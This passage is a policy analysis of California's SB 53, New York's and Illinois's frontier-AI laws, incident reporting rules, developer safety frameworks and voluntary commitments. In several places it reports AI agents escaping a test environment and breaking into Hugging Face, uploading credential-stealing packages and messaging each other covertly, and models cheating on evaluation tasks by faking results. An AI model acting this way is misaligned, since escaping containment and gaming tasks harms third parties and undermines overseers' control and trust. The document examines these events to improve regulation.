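Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law gets the order of events wrong. Governments want incident reports because developers know much more about their models than anyone else does. But under the deception category, developers have no duty to report until someone establishes that a model was deceptive and that catastrophe has become materially more likely. In many cases, nobody can establish this without the information the report was supposed to provide.

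If a city required restaurants to report food poisoning only after they had identified the bacterium and shown that it threatened the whole neighborhood, restaurants would have to do the health department's work before telling it anything. They could also avoid reporting altogether by not investigating.

Two details of California's law make this worse. A report must explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer needs at least a tentative conclusion before it can complete the report. The 15-day reporting period also runs from the discovery of "the critical safety incident", so a developer that is still working out whether its agents were deceptive could argue that the period has not begun.

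The government would probably hear about 50 deaths even without the categories that require harm. A report might still add something about the cause, but the law requires little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list many questions about the Hugging Face incident that such a report would leave unanswered, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before.

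### Internal use

The states require a public transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A model that stays inside the company does not trigger this requirement, but large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The frameworks must also describe how developers review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" in-house. These developers must also send the state periodic confidential summaries of any assessments of internal use.

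Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". Suppose one developer lets 20 researchers use an unreleased model all day, while another lets 3,000 employees ask it occasional questions. Either could count as extensive use, depending on whether the test is how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much they rely on it.

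Kwon and Casper treat the word "extensively" as the threshold for the duties on internal use. It seems to matter less than that, because SB 53 uses it only in the clause about reviewing assessments before a decision. The duty to send summaries applies to any internal use, however limited.

The summaries are due every three months, but a developer in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing. In Illinois, a developer needs the agency's agreement to do this, according to Latham & Watkins.

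The duty also covers only a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can encourage companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat by requiring each large developer to have and follow a framework for assessing internal risks, although the developer writes the framework itself.

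The state also cannot easily check what it receives. Kwon and Casper note that the law requires summaries rather than test results or logs, and that neither California nor New York has a way to verify them independently. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols to regulators before testing. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but these concern compliance with the law as a whole.

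California also limits what officials can do with the summaries. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because surprising behavior inside an AI company is just what federal security officials would want to hear about.

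### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper compared the rules on internal use in the EU, California and New York with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which members of Congress introduced in September 2025. The bill would create an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. They found three gaps, to varying degrees, in all four:

1. **Unclear scope.** It is hard to tell when research on a model becomes use of the model, or whether the rules cover internal use at all.
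2. **Assessments at fixed points.** Developers can change an internal model every day, because no customers depend on a stable version.
3. **Missing information.** Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do.

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When must developers reassess or report? | What do regulators see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, once a developer builds the model into a system it uses | When the developer judges that a change is material | A general framework and serious incident reports; detailed model reports only for release |
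| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | Summaries every three months; framework review every year | Confidential summaries and incident reports; no register of developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined word and only for models connected to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of large developers |
| Federal bill | Developers must cooperate, but the enforcement mechanism applies only to release | Annual updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights, on request |

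Kwon and Casper illustrate the second gap with an example. A company assesses a model in January. In February it trains the model further every day and connects it to more tools, and by March the model's abilities may be very different. The company decides which changes are big enough to require an updated disclosure, and it may have classed each of these as minor. The next quarterly summary would then describe an outdated version of the model.

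The federal bill illustrates the third gap. It would let officials demand a model's weights, far more than any state can demand under the laws in the table. But officials would first need to know that the company had a covered model, and they lack the power to demand the information that would tell them. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the companies, though not their internal models.

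Kwon and Casper wrote before the incidents of 2026, which support their argument about missing information but also complicate it. They argue that internal use sends no signals to the outside world, but in July Hugging Face's staff detected the attack by OpenAI's internal model before OpenAI's staff did. Regulators can hardly rely on victims for this information, because a victim may not know whose model attacked it, and an internal model can behave dangerously without attacking anyone. None of the three gaps explains why California's reporting rule missed the incident. SB 53 can apply to incidents that involve internal use, and requires developers to identify them as such, but it covers only certain kinds of incident.

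### Did anyone evade the rule?

A company would be using a loophole if it split a major upgrade into many small ones to avoid its own criteria for disclosure, but no such case is known. Kwon and Casper write of internal systems that could "evade" oversight, but they do not describe a company that arranged its affairs to evade it. The Hugging Face incident did not involve evading a legal duty either. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly, although California apparently did not require it to tell anyone.

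It is harder to tell whether California drew the rule too narrowly by mistake or on purpose. In 2024 the legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down, and clearer legal liability for harm, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). In his veto letter, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but warned that the bill could curtail innovation.

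SB 53 followed a year later as a compromise. A California Legislature analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. According to ARI, even Newsom said it "does a little, not enough".

California's vetoed bill required audits and its replacement did not, which is strong evidence that the state deliberately left out independent verification.

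The evidence about incidents is weaker. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. Its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the theft or escape of a model's weights, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition did not require deception or an injury. But the veto letter's objection was to the burden on innovation, and the legislature might have kept the wider definition in SB 53 without bringing back the audits.

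Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original. Wiener may be right that it would have served the state better in July, but OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in to steal test answers did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

The text of SB 53 is mixed on whether legislators wanted reports of incidents that hurt nobody. They expressly required death or injury for two of the categories, so they evidently meant to leave out a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. But they required no injury for deception, which suggests that they wanted some warnings before a disaster. In the law's findings, they wrote that reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Another, narrower finding links incident reporting to the effects of AI after deployment, but that is hard to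 reconcile with a form that includes a question about internal use.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. An agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company is evidence of this kind, so the rule is under-inclusive for such incidents. Legislators chose a light law, but nothing suggests that they considered this kind of event and decided not to require reports of it.

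### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if they cause no harm. Deception would still trigger a report but would no longer be required for one. More generally, they would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an event, so it would cover unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, and security failures. They also want more visibility into unreleased models, and they want agencies to have limited power to revise the rules as people learn which incidents matter.

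California's agencies currently have little power to change what counts as a "critical safety incident". The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but the definition is not on the list of topics they must cover. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, but SB 53 does not authorize it to change the definition.

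OpenAI made its own proposal on August 21, 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Under its definition, an event qualifies only if the model's conduct could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

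This would cover the Hugging Face incident but not much else. The table compares it with current law and Arnold and Llerena's approach, on one reading of each.

| Event | Present state definition | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Yes | Yes |
| Agents upload packages to RubyGems that try to steal credentials | Probably not | Probably, if the model was still under test | Yes |
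| Agents pass messages to one another on the German wiki | Doubtful | Probably not, since they compromised nothing confidential | Probably, because it was unexpected |
| A spy steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, because the model did nothing | Yes |

The proposal's coverage of models in training is more useful. SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model only if it "was trained" past the 10^26 threshold, so one that has received 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations arguably doesn't qualify yet, even though its developer is already a frontier developer. If the partly trained model broke out of a test, the developer might have no duty to report it, however much harm the model did.

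### Burden and confidentiality

The usual objection to wider reporting is that it would burden developers. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California environmental law that made it much harder to build housing. OpenAI was particularly worried about state rules that duplicate one another or conflict with federal standards.

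A broad definition could also give the state too many reports to review. Arnold and Llerena mention a study by the evaluator METR, which found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app made a fake version and took a screenshot of that instead. If every such attempt counted as loss of control or deception, developers would be filing reports constantly, and officials might overlook an important one.

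There are several ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with details after the developer has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for them. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymize some of the information. Requiring reports only for events that have effects outside the company would also help, because it would exclude events such as a faked screenshot. It would miss some warning signs, such as an agent disabling its developer's monitoring, so the law would also need to list a few internal events.

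Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 already deals with much of this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. Officials must consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing a report with other parts of government, and they must anonymize their annual summaries of incidents. These protections could apply just as well to more reports. But too much secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn from incidents. Outside experts worked out a good deal about the Hugging Face incident from what the two companies published, and they could not have done that with a confidential filing.

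### What the states have enacted

California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. The order cannot itself amend the law, but it gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent ones.

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18 and include expanded incident reporting, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Newsom could have called a special session before then, but Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 26 that he was still waiting for legislative leaders to agree.

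California passed two laws in 2026 on the outside organizations that check AI systems, but neither requires developers to use these organizations. As of early December, California had not changed its definition of an incident. New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect in January, use the same definition, so the same incident could go unreported in all three.

Each legislature should amend its definition, which is the usual fix for a rule that covers too little. A developer should have to send a short notice once it has reasonable grounds to believe that one of its models, released or not, has escaped from a test environment or entered someone else's computers without permission. Developers should also have to report the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. The states should let an agency add new kinds of incident by rule, because legislators are unlikely to foresee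 the next kind.

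## Safety frameworks that developers write and the law enforces

A state learns from incident reports what has already gone wrong. To prevent harm, SB 53 relies mainly on safety frameworks that large frontier developers write themselves. California can fine a developer for departing from its framework, but it can enforce only the promises the developer has chosen to make. In September 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking some of the promises in its framework.

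### What SB 53 makes binding

The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could lead to catastrophe, the protections that follow, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights.

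The statute specifies which topics a framework must address but lets the developer decide what to say about them. For example, a developer has to explain how it defines its thresholds, but it may set them wherever it likes. It could apparently even satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses any.

Several other duties tie the framework to what the developer actually does:

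- The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, including summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their results.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

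The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and nobody else can sue for these penalties.

Suppose a city lets each swimming pool write its own safety rules and fines any pool that breaks them. One pool promises two lifeguards at all times, and another promises "appropriate supervision". If each has a single lifeguard on a busy Saturday, only the first pool has clearly broken its rules, so its lawyers will probably suggest making them vaguer.

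### Four lawful ways out

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities.

Developers can avoid breaking their commitments by making them vague. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using these tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it doesn't release a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels". Some vagueness is unavoidable because tests of dangerous abilities are imprecise. But to prove a violation, the Attorney General might have to show that using a tier was practicable, or that OpenAI's judgment wasn't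 holistic.

A developer can also set its thresholds high. If two companies give the same 100 hacking tasks to equally capable models and each model solves 70, a company with a threshold of 60 must apply its extra protections, but one with a threshold of 90 complies with the law without applying its own. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control covers only models that are better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and a model could do a lot of damage before it reached that level. OpenAI also tailors its protections to the model "as appropriate" instead of attaching specific ones to each tier.

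Developers can also avoid a safety commitment through exceptions, which they may interpret themselves when the commitment is about to apply. In February, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an older document on severe risks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

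Finally, a developer can amend its framework before a release. Suppose a company discovers on September 1 that a model has crossed a threshold that requires two more months of testing. It deletes the requirement on September 2, releases the model on September 3, and publishes the amended framework with a justification by October 2. A court might hold the company to the version it has published, but then the company could publish the change before the release. SB 53 requires a justification but does not specify what counts as a good one.

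*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, a few weeks before it released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, so the rewrite is not evidence that it was avoiding its own rules. But a developer usually discovers that its rules need changing when a new model tests them, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a revision is honest or just convenient.

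### What the legislature left open on purpose

The freedom to choose a lax standard, such as an openly adopted high threshold, is a deliberate omission under the five-question test. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that they intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". They had seen the governor veto a stronger bill the year before.

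Lawmakers probably didn't mean to let companies be evasive about their standards. They also found that developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A framework so vague that nobody can tell what the developer will do complies with the law's wording but defeats this purpose. This is a loophole if the developer made the framework vague to avoid liability. Otherwise, it is a sign that the rule is under-inclusive.

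SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague. A precise promise carried little legal risk when frameworks were voluntary, but now it can lead to a fine. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond them. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. This arrangement is sensible for a company that wants to do more than the law requires without becoming liable for it. It also means the Attorney General may be unable to enforce some of OpenAI's more demanding commitments as part of the framework SB 53 requires, although the ban on misleading statements still applies to them.

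### The complaint about Astra

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published no risk tier for any of them. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules and are only required to "follow through".

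OpenAI had promised somewhat less than the complaint implies, and the gaps in what it published are not equally serious.

| Risk | What the framework provides | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | No tier, but a "Critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three tiers | No tier |
| Harmful manipulation | No list of tiers; the approach "remains exploratory" | No tier |
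| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No tier, but a section on alignment |

The missing tier for cyberattacks hardly matters, because readers can infer it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. This is close to the framework's definition of tier 3.

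They can't do this for loss of control, which according to the Midas Project the Preparedness Framework does not assess. This part of the complaint is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the word "tier":

1. Either OpenAI assessed Astra's loss-of-control risk under its framework, or it did not.
2. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary and the results by the time it released Astra. The statute itself imposes this duty, so OpenAI could not have drafted its way out of it.
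3. If it did not, it departed from the framework, which states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk.
4. OpenAI therefore broke the law in either case, unless it published the assessment under another name or had a valid reason not to make one.

The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" might supply a reason. It would be hard to argue in September that assessing loss of control was inappropriate, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face two months earlier. Assessing it might still have been impracticable, since OpenAI warns that these tiers "may evolve substantially".

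OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it published the assessment under another name. SB 53 lets developers include the transparency report in a longer document, such as the system card that describes a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, or whether the model behaves as intended, and its tests include a "honeypot", a situation designed to elicit misbehavior. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the section's discussion of limitations, acknowledging that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If these tests were its assessment of loss of control, the complaint may be only that OpenAI did not label them as such.

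OpenAI didn't make this argument in its statements to Fortune. It said that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how the company's practices fitted specific legal requirements. This doesn't really answer the complaint, because OpenAI designated the newer document as its framework under California law, so it has to follow that one.

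The Midas Project is therefore accusing OpenAI of breaking its promise and failing to publish what the statute requires, not of exploiting a loophole. It is uncertain whether there was a breach, partly because the promise is so loosely worded. If OpenAI avoided liability only because of the words "where appropriate and practicable", the case would show how a framework can create a loophole. If each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

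### What the authorities have done

By early December, no penalty under SB 53 for the missing tiers had become public. California sued OpenAI on November 16, but mainly over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the company's risky activities. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

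California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a violation of SB 53, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate other statutes. It probably used the older laws partly because SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines, and the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change what it does.

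Private groups have taken a similar route. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. That argument goes far beyond asking the companies to follow their own frameworks.

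The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, even an official who can issue subpoenas may struggle to find out whether a developer has followed its framework.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois addresses this problem by requiring each large frontier developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

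The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework, and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor must then report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as for other violations of the Act.

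An audit of this kind would suit the Astra complaint. The auditor could ask to see the loss-of-control assessment, and if there wasn't one, the public would find out. California would benefit too, since its Attorney General could read the published report and OpenAI will probably use much the same framework in both states.

An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised to do, so a framework that promises "appropriate" protections gives the auditor little to measure them against. Established auditing standards cover matters such as independence and the quality of evidence, but there is no comparable consensus yet on how safe a frontier model should be. The developer also chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which may discourage harsh findings. An annual audit is also slow for an industry in which OpenAI released three notable models between June and September.

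### The case for leaving the content to developers

The state could write the safety commitments itself, so that auditors could hold developers to more than their own promises. SB 53 doesn't do this, and Ziosi and colleagues defend that choice in their Carnegie report on the law, published in November. They argue that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. They propose to "trust but verify". Companies should design the safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies should check their claims.

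The science does seem too unsettled for detailed substantive rules. In several industries, companies must present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, describes safety cases as something to build towards. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A list of compulsory tests written in 2025 would probably not have included a test for hundreds of agents cooperating in a break-in.

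Fixed rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research. A smaller rival would find the same measures harder to afford, and would waste its money if they turned out to be the wrong ones.

These are good reasons not to write a single safety standard into the statute, but they don't justify vague frameworks. A developer that is unsure where to set a threshold can still state clearly which one it chose. Clear frameworks would also produce better evidence about which practices work, and Ziosi and colleagues want the law to produce that evidence.

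The "verify" half of their approach is also weaker in SB 53 than the slogan suggests, because the law gives officials no express power to inspect a model or reject a framework. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen the organizations and methods for evaluating AI systems, and they see the level of detail in frameworks as an important choice for the state. Both would help, but even good evaluators need access and something specific to check.

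### Minimum content

A legislature can require more of frameworks without deciding how safe a model must be. SB 53 already specifies the topics. The next step would be rules on form, such as these:

- For each threshold, the developer names the evidence that would show a model has crossed it and the protections that would follow.
- The framework lists every exception, and the developer discloses each time it relies on one.
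- With each release, the developer publishes a result for every category of risk, or explains why it has none.
- A change that relaxes the framework applies only to models released at least 30 days after the developer publishes it.

Rules on substance would go further by setting the thresholds or the protections themselves. The table compares both options with audits.

| Problem | Annual audit | Rules on form | Rules on substance |
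|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | Auditor can recommend clearer wording | Largely solved | Solved where the law sets the criteria |
| High thresholds | Not solved | Visible, but still lawful | Solved, if the law sets them well |
| Exceptions | Auditor checks that the developer met its own conditions | Visible before and after use | Limited to those the law allows |
| Amendment before release | Not solved if the developer followed the new version | Delayed and public | Cannot go below the legal minimum |
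| Broken promises | Easier to detect | Easier to prove | Easier to prove |

Rules on form would have helped with both of the Midas Project's complaints. Under them, OpenAI would have had to write the condition about independent work into its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and to publish a loss-of-control result for Astra or explain its absence.

However, if a framework names an exact test score, a developer might train its model to score just below it, or treat a low score as proof of safety. OpenAI has a fair reason for relying on judgment, and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The law could let developers use their judgment to treat a model as more dangerous than its scores indicate, but not less.

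The Attorney General should respond to the Astra complaint by asking OpenAI for its loss-of-control assessment and seeking a penalty if OpenAI never made one or withheld the results. To fix the weakness in the law, California and New York should adopt rules on form and require an annual audit, as Illinois does. Illinois should add the rules on form before its first audits in 2028. Rules on substance can wait until there is better evidence about what they should require.

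## Voluntary commitments where no statute applies

California can hold a developer to its safety framework because SB 53 requires the developer to have one. But many of the best-known promises about frontier AI are not backed by any statute. Developers made them to a president, at an international summit or to the public, often on matters where federal law has no rule. The word "loophole", which critics of these promises often use, doesn't fit well where there is no law to get around.

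### Four rounds of promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the commitments under safety, security and public trust. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

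The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. A company could have released a model as powerful as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without doing any of the promised tests. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Sixteen companies made the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set its own thresholds for when a model's risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

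President Trump's version came on September 29, 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined him in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems
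- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the response

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies also helped write it. According to a report cited by Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early draft before the meeting.

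The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have now agreed that by December 31 they will form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

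On November 9, several governments and companies signed the Paris Call, whose text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers committed to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown commitment goes further than the EU AI Act, which may not cover unreleased models. But developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The signatories merely "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

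It is not entirely clear who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the Canadian list has six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Canada said that more signatories could join, which may explain why the Dutch list has more countries. Doubt about the parties would be a serious defect in a contract, but it hardly matters here because nobody can sue to enforce the declaration.

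### Did companies keep the promises of 2023?

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept the eight White House commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

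The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The three indicators in that area were cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights.

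These scores measure published evidence of compliance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company's silence about security is the easiest to excuse, since it has good reasons not to reveal its defenses to thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

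The scores could also be too generous. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and a company might pass by publishing a confident blog post about them. The study also can't show whether a company changed its behavior because of the promise or would have done the same anyway. The White House had created no mechanism for checking the promises, and the study shows that 17 months after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the group had promised.

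The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluator METR, lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one. But a company can publish a framework without following it. It is too early to assess the 2026 accord because its first deadlines fall at the end of December.

### Who can enforce a promise

A promise is usually enforceable as a contract only if the other side gives something in return. If a hospital pays a developer for a model and the developer agrees to have it audited, the hospital can sue if no audit takes place. The White House paid nothing for the commitments developers made in 2023, and members of the public were not parties to them. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without payment if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. But an ordinary citizen would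 struggle to show a loss from relying on a statement about model weights.

Deception law is more promising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. State attorneys general have similar powers. Investors can also sue a company that sells them shares using false statements, which will matter more to Anthropic once it is publicly traded.

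When a broken promise counts as deception depends largely on timing. Suppose a developer announces in March that an outside auditor will test every new model before release:

- **It never meant to hire an auditor.** The announcement was deceptive from the start.
- **It meant to, but releases an untested model in June while the promise is still on its website.** The website now misleads anyone who reads it, so this is probably deceptive too.
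- **It withdraws the promise in May, says so publicly, and releases an untested model in June.** By June the company is no longer telling anyone that it tests its models, so there is usually nothing deceptive about the release.

The law therefore punishes a company for violating its stated policy, but not for changing that policy, unless the change applies retroactively to people who relied on the old one. Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, promised not to rent out its customers' personal data, then revised its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. The FTC challenged this as unfair in 2004. A customer who bought a year's access to an AI model because of a safety promise might have a similar complaint, but most people a dangerous model could harm are not customers.

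The sanctions are also slow. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

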